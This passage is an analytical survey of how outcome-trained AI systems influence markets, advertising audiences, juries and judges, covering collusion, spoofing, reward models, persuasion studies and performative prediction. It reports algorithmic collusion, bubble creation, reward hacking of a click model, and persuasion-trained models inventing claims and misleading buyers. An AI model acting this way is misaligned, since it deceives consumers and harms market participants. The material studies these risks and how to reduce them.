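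Suppose the trader also displays an order to sell 400 shares, intending to withdraw it before anyone can accept. The market makers count it as part of the total, and the price falls by $2. The trader's best purchase is now 1,200 shares at an expected $104, which raises the profit from $5,000 to $7,200. Traders call this spoofing. A system that maximises profit has the same reason to place the fake order as to limit the size of the real one, since both get it a better price.

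US law uses the trader's intention to distinguish splitting up a purchase from placing orders only to cancel them. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures markets, has expressly banned bids and offers that a trader intends, when placing them, to cancel before anyone accepts. Cancelling is not an offence in itself, and electronic traders cancel most of their orders, often because the price has moved. The ban doesn't apply to a fund that splits up a purchase, because the fund wants every part to go through. For shares, US authorities rely on more general laws against fraud and manipulation.

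Intention is harder to establish when a program has learned its own strategy. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal case under the US ban on spoofing. The programmer who wrote his trading software testified about what Coscia had asked for. If a system trained on outcomes discovered spoofing by itself, prosecutors might find no such request. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intention, because it also covers orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

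A developer can prevent spoofing more directly by limiting the system to orders that execute at once, the only kind in Kyle's model. But the system then can't post an offer and wait, which often gets a patient trader a better price. It can also still mislead others with real trades.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Now suppose two traders both know that the payout will be $110, and λ stays at 0.005. If each maximises its own profit given the other's order, each orders about 667 shares, the expected price is $106.67 and each earns about $2,222. If each ordered only 500, the expected price would be $105 and each would earn $2,500, which is 12.5% more. But either trader could then increase its own profit at the other's expense by ordering 750. Two firms choosing how much to produce have the same incentive.

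Dou and colleagues tested whether learning programs would give in to this temptation. They replaced the informed traders in a modified version of Kyle's model with two programs that used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with an estimated long-run value Q for every order size x in every situation s. After each trade it updated one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, x) + α · (profit + ρ · best Q in the next situation).

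The researchers set α, the weight on new experience, at 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. A program usually chose the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one of the 15 order sizes at random, less often over time. The situation consisted of the current payout and the previous round's payout and price. The programs couldn't communicate, and their only information about each other came from the price.

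The market also contained investors who ignored news about the payout and bought more when the price was low. The market maker's objective included its stock of shares as well as accurate pricing. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs. A run counted as finished only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

Dou and colleagues measured collusion by

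Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the programs' average profit, π_N is the profit of traders who compete and π_M is the profit of a perfect cartel. When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, Δ averaged about 0.75. In money this was only about 10% more than competing traders would earn, because even a perfect cartel of two gains little, as the 12.5% in the example suggests.

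In this quiet market the programs used a price-trigger strategy. Both held back as long as the last price had moved only moderately with the payout. When it had moved further, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which reduced both programs' profits, and then held back again. The researchers confirmed this by forcing one trained program to order too much for one round. It earned more in that round, but in the next round both programs traded aggressively and did worse. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables and retrained them, Δ fell to zero.

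In noisy markets, prices reveal too little about a rival's orders for this to work, and the programs didn't react when one of them over-ordered. They still earned more than competing traders, because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order happens to coincide with a surge of noise orders in the same direction, it loses a lot of money. The program then greatly underestimates how profitable that order size is and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If a large order gets lucky, the program overestimates its profitability, but keeps repeating it until later results correct the estimate. The programs therefore gradually stop placing large orders. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price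 more.

The economist Hao Yang, who discussed the work at a 2025 workshop on AI in finance, observed that such programs have no model of their opponent and can't reason strategically. They learned to punish a rival anyway, so leaving out a response model may not be enough to make an outcome-trained system safe. Hiding the previous price was more effective in the quiet market, but it would probably do little in a noisy one, where the programs hardly use the price.

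### Objections to the collusion result

The most basic objection is to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, so traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short term by defecting at the others' expense. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, also require that firms respond to a defector in a way that makes defecting unprofitable. Only the quiet market meets this stricter definition. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the noisy case as a learning trap, and mention research suggesting that programs compete more when their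 designers force them to keep experimenting. Other investors lose money in both markets, but a regulator might need a ban on punishing rivals in the quiet one and better training in the noisy one.

Yang also doubted that real firms train their programs for so long, or that market conditions stay constant enough for such training to work. Dou and colleagues reply that live training is too costly, so hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets first. Simulation could supply the billions of rounds, but in the experiment both programs learned together in the same market, and rival funds would normally train separately. Separately trained programs might fail to sustain the price-trigger strategy, much as separately trained copies of the Diplomacy program DORA played badly together. Researchers could test this by pairing programs from different training runs.

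In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein argues that the results should be taken seriously because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory. This is true, but the simulated market can still differ from a real one. Goldstein writes that the programs collude at low and high levels of noise "but not in the middle", whereas the 2025 paper reports above-competitive profits at every level, with a dip in the middle. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) extends the question from simple tables of estimates to neural networks that split up large orders. It links their extra profits to memory, which fits the result of hiding the past price.

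### Moving the price on purpose

The programs in the first study raised their profits by trading less. Goldstein describes newer experiments with Dou and Ji in which programs can also plan by anticipating how today's trades will affect later rounds. The market includes momentum traders, who buy because the price has risen. After good news, the planning programs buy together and push the price above what the asset is worth. They then sell to the momentum traders before the price falls. According to the abstract of Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the programs settle on creating and exploiting such bubbles when momentum trading is strong, again without communicating.

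Every one of these trades is real, so a ban on orders that a trader means to cancel wouldn't cover them. General laws against manipulation might, but Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms. The planning programs also go further than Kyle's trader, because they choose today's order partly to make other people buy tomorrow. Their developers rewarded only profit, and the programs learned to do this once they could plan and had followers to exploit. A fund could remove much of the opportunity by having a separate system choose the target holding from the forecast and letting the execution system decide only how to reach it. The execution system could then no longer buy extra shares to sell to followers, though it could still time its purchases to influence them.

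### Language models in live markets

Funds can also use a language model to trade. Testing one on historical prices is unreliable because a current model's training data already includes how a past month such as March 2020 turned out (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Researchers have therefore turned to live tests.

The best-known of these is Alpha Arena, which the AI lab Nof1 ran for just over two weeks in late 2025. Six models each received $10,000 of real money and the same prompts. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* describes how they traded cryptocurrency on the exchange Hyperliquid using perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 each ended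 with between $4,100 and $5,800, and the six together lost about 30% of their money. Two weeks in one volatile market is too little evidence to separate skill from luck, and newer models have replaced all six.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran a longer and broader test. For 50 days, 21 models divided a portfolio among 15 US shares and funds, or among ten contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models received current prices and news, so they couldn't rely on remembered outcomes. Models that ranked highly on LMArena, a popular comparison of chatbots, didn't necessarily trade well. This suggests general ability is a poor guide to trading results, though 50 days is still a short time to judge an investor.

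Neither test shows much about how a model handles its own price impact. LiveTradeBench only simulated its trades. Yu and colleagues assumed they would barely have affected prices, which is reasonable for shares as heavily traded as Nvidia's but less certain for a small betting market. Alpha Arena's orders were real and could move prices, but the accounts were tiny. Without borrowing, $10,000 buys 100 shares at $100, which would shift the price by only 50 cents even in the thin market of Kyle's example.

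Someone investing $10,000 can reasonably ignore price impact too, so these tests are a sensible way for them to check whether a model's forecasts and choice of investments make money. A large fund needs to know whether the model would order 1,000 shares or 3,000, and whether it would start to exploit traders who follow its orders. Simulated markets can let orders move prices, but Yu and colleagues regard existing ones mainly as places to study behaviour, because their trades don't closely match those in real markets. Until simulators improve, a fund would do better to use the model for forecasts and a separate rule for order sizes, with price impact estimated from the fund's own past trades.

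## Marketing: training on the audience's response

Training a system on its counterparts' real responses is far easier in marketing than in litigation. Thousands of people can see an online advertisement in a day, and the advertiser knows how many of them clicked on it, whereas court cases give a developer feedback slowly. Meta has trained a model this way and compared it with an imitation-trained model in a large trial.

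### How Meta trained AdLlama

Meta offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation, which uses a language model to suggest other versions of an advertisement they enter. Advertisers can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions at once. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool's first models learned by imitation. They trained on existing advertisements paired with rewrites by contractors or a larger language model, which followed instructions such as "make clear" or "focus selling point". Training rewarded the models for producing text similar to these rewrites, whether or not anyone would click on it.

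The researchers then trained a new model, AdLlama, on clicks. They started from past advertisements for which advertisers had written and tested several texts themselves. The texts for each advertisement ran with the same image, title and target audience, so the researchers could attribute differences in click rate to the wording. They kept texts with at least 2,000 views and assembled about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click rate than the other.

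From these pairs they trained a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to a text y written for a prompt x. The scores translate into a prediction about any two texts:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A text that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of getting more clicks per view. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs not used in training, only a little better than chance.

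Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the second of their imitation models. The model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and training raised the average of

r(x, y) − β · D − α · length(y).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which kept Diplodocus close to human play and here penalises the model for drifting from how it wrote before. The last term discourages long texts, which the model otherwise tended to produce. Even with both penalties, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant after enough training while their scores kept rising, because the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version to release by checking the texts against a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human ratings.

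AdLlama is outcome-trained, but it learned from old responses to other people's advertisements. It received no feedback on how its own texts performed.

### What the trial measured

For ten weeks from 16 February 2024, Meta randomly assigned about half of 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama and the rest to the imitation-trained model. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the standard error, the true relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

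The trial uses real work with real counterparts to compare two of the five ways of specifying a brief: resemblance to good examples and predicted response. On its central estimate, 100,000 views would bring an advertiser about 3,100 clicks with the imitation objective and 3,300 with the predicted-response objective. Most advertisers would want the extra 200 clicks, but the imitation model alone would get most of the total.

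However, this figure only roughly measures how much response is lost with an output-directed objective. Meta's delivery system favoured whichever versions did well, so both groups' ads were selected for response. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, which gave the delivery system more to choose from. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more versions rather than better ones.

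Stronger training could also reduce accuracy more. AdLlama had 7 billion parameters, a weak reward model and a single round of training on old data. On the other hand, the researchers trained it on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, and a text can attract clicks from people who won't buy. They didn't report whether AdLlama's texts were less accurate than the imitation model's.

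The trial also cannot show what happens once rivals adapt. The 17,217 advertisers who received AdLlama were a small fraction of those on Facebook, so they competed mostly against businesses without it. If some of their extra clicks would otherwise have gone to rivals' advertisements, the gain would shrink as those rivals adopted the same tool.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each firm's share of it equals its share of their total spending on advertising. A firm that spends x while its rival spends y earns

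100 · x / (x + y) − x.

A firm gains by spending one more unit as long as that unit brings in more than one unit of sales, which is true until 100y / (x + y)² falls to 1, where x is the firm's spending and y is its rival's. If both firms follow this rule, each spends 25, gets half the market and nets 25. If neither spent anything and they split the market equally, each would net 50. But this arrangement would not last, because a firm that spent just 1 while its rival spent nothing would take the whole market and net 99.

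Now suppose an AI system writes advertisements that make each unit of spending count double.

| Who has the better advertisements | Each firm spends | Firm A nets | Firm B nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Firm A only | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Firm A gains 19.4 from adopting the system if Firm B doesn't have it, and 13.9 if Firm B does. Each firm should therefore adopt it whatever the other does, but once both have it they earn exactly what they earned before. A trial that gave the system to Firm A alone would measure the 19.4 correctly, but the two firms together would not gain twice that amount if both adopted it.

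Advertising can enlarge a real market by telling people about products they didn't know existed, and some of AdLlama's extra clicks probably came from people who would otherwise have clicked on nothing. But to the extent that firms compete for the same buyers, the value of a persuasive text depends on how persuasive the rival's text is. A firm that keeps using a model trained by imitation may do well until its competitors stop using one.

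### *Moloch's Bargain*

If rivals' gains in persuasion cancel out, anything they gave up to get them is a pure loss. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests whether honesty is one of those things. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that forces everyone to sacrifice something they value.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions on Amazon. Their instructions were to stay true to the description. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers said what they thought of each and chose one to buy. GPT-4o mini played all the customers, using short character biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

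El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the pitch that most customers had chosen, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The text feedback method also trained it as a response model, by having it predict what the customers had said about both pitches. GPT-4o then checked for misrepresentation in pitches for 1,024 new products. The win rates below compare each trained model with its untrained version, and 50% is a tie.

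| Model and training method | Win rate | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, it praised the "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described a soft silicone that the product description didn't mention.

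El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The largest relative rise in deceptive marketing, 57% for Qwen, came with almost no gain in sales. That rise is from roughly 9 to 15 deceptive pitches out of 1,024, a difference that chance could easily produce. They checked the deception grader against human judgement on only 20 sales pitches, too few to establish its accuracy when the rate it measures is about 1%.

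The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, and did so again when El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles. The largest increase with those profiles was from 2.44% to 3.58%.

They ran the same experiment with election speeches and social media posts, and the results varied more. The rate of invented figures in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with text feedback. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback and to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning. Across all three tasks, 18 of the 20 measurements of bad behaviour rose with the biographical audience, but 7 fell with the demographic audience.

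The table also shows that deception can explain very little of the gain in sales. Text feedback added misrepresentation to about 0.3% of Llama's pitches. Even if this had raised those pitches' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the overall win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9. Unless the grader missed many misleading pitches, a seller who discarded the misleading ones would have kept nearly all of the gain.

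When El and Zou matched the two trained versions of each model against each other, the win rates were within half a point of 50%. Each Llama version had beaten the untrained model by about 6 points. Most of that advantage disappeared against a trained rival, as it does in the contest between the two firms, but the extra misrepresentation remained. The test was only a single round, and neither side retrained in response to the other.

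El and Zou also checked whether real people preferred the trained model's pitches. They showed 49 pairs of pitches to 38 people, who chose the pitch by the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence because it treats all 925 choices as independent, even though many came from the same person or concerned the same pair. Participants also judged only which description would make them more likely to buy, without spending money or receiving a product.

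### Stronger training and simulated listeners

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used more intensive training and found a much larger effect. The experiment trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easier to spot than in an open-ended sales pitch. Another language model played a juror and reported its belief in a conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was almost entirely the change in this belief.

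With a sceptical juror, who initially put the chance of conviction at 10%, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The increase carried over to a task the models hadn't trained on, in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The larger model's invented claims more than doubled in that task.

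Some of this was not deliberate lying. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, and the models got worse at recognising inventions as training went on. But even after the researchers trained the models to recognise inventions almost perfectly, the models used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded once they were trained only to be believed.

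A direct penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic that a grader found, which cut the average number of kinds per case by more than half. With the penalty, the models became only about a quarter more persuasive during training, far less than when the reward depended only on belief. Penalties reduced coercion more than distortion. They also leave in place the reward for influencing the listener, which some other designs try to remove.

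These results may not apply well to real buyers, because a simulated listener may reward tactics that people dislike. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones at the same points in sales conversations. After a pitch, real customers kept considering the purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. After a push to close the sale, real customers resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated ones 10.7%. A system trained on such a simulator would learn to pitch and push more than real customers would tolerate, much as the negotiating systems of 2017 learned to repeat demands that only their simulated partner would accept.

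Models can also mislead in competitive markets without being trained on sales, so removing outcome training doesn't guarantee honest advertisements. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines competing businesses run by language models, in a setting that wasn't designed to provoke deception. A classifier judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Businesses sent more of these emails when they were short of stock and after receiving one themselves. More capable models were no more or less likely to send them. *Toolflation* (2026) describes other simulated markets in which AI merchants told to beat a rival claimed features their products lacked, even when also told to be honest. It also cites a study in which some models deceived customers when they had an incentive to, while others almost never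 did.

### Persuasion and accuracy with human audiences

The largest experiments on training for persuasion concern politics, where researchers can measure a change of opinion right after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models. They checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

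The study tested two main ways of making open models more persuasive. The first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This produced no significant gain in persuasion, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. The second drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's opinion most. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. In the second method, the model writing the replies was not trained to persuade, so selecting replies by their predicted effect on opinion was enough to make the conversation less accurate.

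Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, whether accurate or not, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. A reward for changing opinions probably favours replies with many factual claims, and errors increase with the number of claims. This is consistent with the figures for El and Zou's sales pitches, and it suggests that a seller could check claims and remove the false ones without losing much persuasiveness. In Wei and colleagues' results, however, invention was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the simulated juror's belief. When the audience is human, Hackenburg and colleagues' results should count for more because they come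 from people.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested written political arguments on 835 people and got nearly the opposite result. Imitating persuasive arguments made their model more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing (0.03). They used one small model, which they had first trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing the task, so the result may not generalise. But it shows that training on responses doesn't automatically beat imitation. Meta had 7 million pairs to learn from, and few sellers have anything comparable.

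Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the finding about facts in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, instructing models to rely on information made no difference to their persuasiveness on average, but it made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. They also compared the models with real campaign advertisements. On one immigration policy, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. The conversational format may explain much of this gap, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. An AI system that only writes advertisements would lack this advantage.

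### The law on deceptive advertising

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, considers an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the advertiser intended to mislead anyone, so an advertiser can't excuse a false claim by saying a model wrote it. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, and the European Union also bans misleading commercial practices.

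An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. The claim that the watch case is silicone would be a problem under this rule even if it were true, because the model had no grounds for it. "High-quality materials" is harder to classify, since the law generally tolerates vague praise that no reasonable buyer would treat as fact.

Developers can easily enforce the rule on evidence by having a checker compare claims with the seller's records, as in a negotiation. Misleading omissions are harder to catch because the checker has to judge what a reasonable buyer would conclude from the whole advertisement.

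Honest firms can also benefit from the law. Suppose false claims make a unit of spending count double in the contest between the two firms. If both lie, neither earns more than if both were honest, and their customers are worse off. A ban that binds both firms therefore lowers neither firm's profit compared with a market in which both lie. But to deter a firm that cares only about profit, the expected penalty must exceed the 19.4 it could gain by being the only liar.

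## Predicting other actors without trying to influence them

Fines and penalties discourage some kinds of influence, but a system that scores well by influencing people still has an incentive to do so. Several researchers have looked for ways to remove that incentive while leaving the system free to predict what people will do. A textbook model of two competing firms gives a first idea of what the system might lose as a result.

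### Two firms choosing quantities

Two firms sell the same product and have no production costs. Each chooses how much to make, and the price is 120 minus their total output. A firm that makes q₁ while its rival makes q₂ therefore earns

q₁ · (120 − q₁ − q₂).

If the firm takes its rival's quantity as given, its best output is (120 − q₂)/2. When both firms reason this way, each produces 40 units, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600.

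Now suppose the first firm moves first and the rival sees its choice. The first firm knows the rival will cut its output by half a unit for every extra unit the first firm makes, so the first firm makes 60. The rival responds with 30, the price falls to 30, and the first firm earns 1,800 while the rival earns 900.

The first firm predicts its rival correctly in both cases. In the first case it treats the rival's quantity as fixed, and in the second it recognizes that its own choice can change that quantity. A firm that declines to influence its rival earns 200 less than it could have, a loss of about 11%.

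Steering also requires commitment. Once the rival has settled on 30, the first firm could earn more by making 45, for a profit of 2,025. If the rival expects the first firm to cut back, it has no reason to stop at 30. If the two firms keep adjusting to each other's latest quantity, both gradually return to 40.

Buyers are better off when the first firm steers, since they get 90 units at a price of 30 instead of 80 at a price of 40. So steering isn't harmful in itself. It worries safety researchers because a system that gains by changing other people's behaviour may use any method that works, while the two-firm model allows only one method, which is harmless.

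### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drew the same distinction for any predictive model whose predictions affect what it predicts. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise once people are using that model. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of model θ on the cases that arise while model φ is in use. There are then two ways to define the best model:

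- A model θ_S is stable if no other model has a lower risk on D(θ_S), the cases that θ_S itself brings about.
- A model θ_O is optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), where changing the model also changes the cases.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas can also describe a court. Suppose a service publishes the chance that judges will grant each motion. Half the motions are strong and half are weak, and without the forecasts judges would grant 70% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones. Each percentage point that a forecast is above 50% raises the share judges grant by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

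| Forecaster | Forecast for strong motions | Share granted | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, while the optimal forecast is almost seven points too high. The optimal forecast still has a lower squared error because its exaggeration makes the judges' rulings more uniform and so easier to predict. The optimal forecaster therefore influences the judges, although its score measures only accuracy. An accuracy score is output-directed only if the cases used for scoring don't depend on the forecasts.

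Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, separate the two ways a new model θ can do well after replacing an old model φ:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They call lowering the first term learning, because the model fits the existing cases better. They call lowering the bracketed term steering, because the model brings about cases that are easier for it to predict. They also note that the optimal model corresponds to the choice of a firm that moves first, like the 60 in the two-firm market. The stable model corresponds to the 40.

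Ordinary retraining tends to reach the stable model. When the service starts with a forecast of 70%, judges grant 74% of strong motions. It raises its forecast to 74%, judges then grant 74.8%, and the forecast soon settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the cases don't change too sharply with the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. The optimal model is harder to find because a developer can observe D(θ) only by putting θ into use. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most later research has looked for stable models, and methods for finding optimal ones need much stricter assumptions.

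A stable model can still change the outcomes it predicts. In the example, judges grant 75% of strong motions instead of 70%, and nobody could tell from the service's data that the service caused the increase. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

How much a developer loses by not steering people depends on its performative power, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's term for the largest average change the developer could cause in people's behaviour or data. The investor with $10,000 has almost no such power, because their orders barely move the price, and so loses almost nothing. A lawyer whose brief goes to a single judge may have a lot of this power over the ruling.

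### Shaping an opponent that learns

The rival firm reacts to a single choice. An opponent that learns over many rounds gives a system more to influence, because the system can affect what the opponent learns. In ordinary learning, each player repeatedly adjusts its strategy θ₁ in the direction that raises its own payoff V₁, which is the gradient ∂V₁/∂θ₁. In 2017 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is about to take a learning step of size η, and adds a term for the effect of its own strategy on that step. When each strategy is a single number, the player follows

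∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

In the added term, the first bracket measures how much the opponent's strategy matters to the player. The second measures how the player's strategy changes the direction in which the opponent will learn.

For the two firms, the brackets are −q₁ and −1, so the added term is η · q₁. When both firms make 40, the ordinary gradient is zero, so an ordinary learner has no reason to change, but the added term pushes a LOLA firm to make more. If η is 0.5 and only the first firm uses LOLA, it settles at 60 while its rival learns to make 30. The first firm gets the leader's profit without formally moving first. If both firms use LOLA, their attempts to gain an advantage cancel out, as with persuasive advertisements. Each makes 48 and earns 1,152, less than the 1,600 each would earn as an ordinary learner facing another.

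Shaping can also help both players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Ordinary learners usually learn to defect, whereas two LOLA players often learn tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

LOLA requires a model of how the opponent learns, and the method wrongly treats the opponent as if it weren't trying to shape the LOLA player in return. Later researchers worked on versions that handle this better. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues showed that a system can shape opponents without LOLA's added term. Their method, model-free opponent shaping, has the system play a series of games against a learning opponent and rewards it for its total over the series. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds ways to shape the opponent. By 2025 researchers had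 applied similar methods to agents built on language models.

To prevent steering, a developer therefore has to leave out the LOLA term and also avoid rewarding the system for what its opponents learn from it. Training on separate games against fixed opponents meets the second condition, but training on a firm's total profit over years of dealing with the same rivals doesn't.

### Control incentives

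Developers would like to find such incentives before training a system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. The variables include the system's decision and its score.

In the warehouse company's case, the decision is which draft to file, and the score is whether the judge grants the motion. The draft can affect the ruling through the judge's view of the legal merits. It can also affect the ruling through the judge's goodwill towards the company, which is how mentioning the company's donations to charity would help.

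A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if it could change its expected score by letting its decision affect X alone, while everything else stayed as it was. Formally, let U be the score and let U with subscript X_d be the score when X takes the value it would have under decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of choosing,

E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Everitt and colleagues proved that an incentive to influence a variable X is possible in a diagram exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. A system rewarded for the ruling can therefore have incentives to influence both the judge's view of the merits and the judge's goodwill. A system scored against a rubric has neither incentive, because no arrow runs from the judge to its score. If the score is a senior litigator's approval, the path runs through the litigator's opinion,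 so the system can have an incentive to influence that opinion instead.

The test shows whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. It requires the developer to know the diagram. It doesn't account for side effects, so a system may well change a variable it has no incentive to control.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a behavioural test. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. They asked GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the person to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the person an ambulance.

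A law firm could test a drafting system in a similar way, by telling it that the judge's goodwill towards the company is already settled. If the donations then disappear from the draft, the system had probably included them to win goodwill. But the result can be misleading, as when GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused after the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the danger easier to recognise, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

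Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove a system's incentive to influence people. Suppose a system recommends a series of posts and scores a point for every click. It can raise its score by changing the user's opinions so that later clicks are easier to get. If the developer instead rewards the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions no longer raises the score. This works because the opinions change between one post and the next. But a judge may read a brief only once, and any effect on the judge's goodwill happens during the same reading as the effect of the legal argument. The developer therefore needs a way to count the argument's effect and ignore the effect on goodwill.

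### Two drafts and one judge

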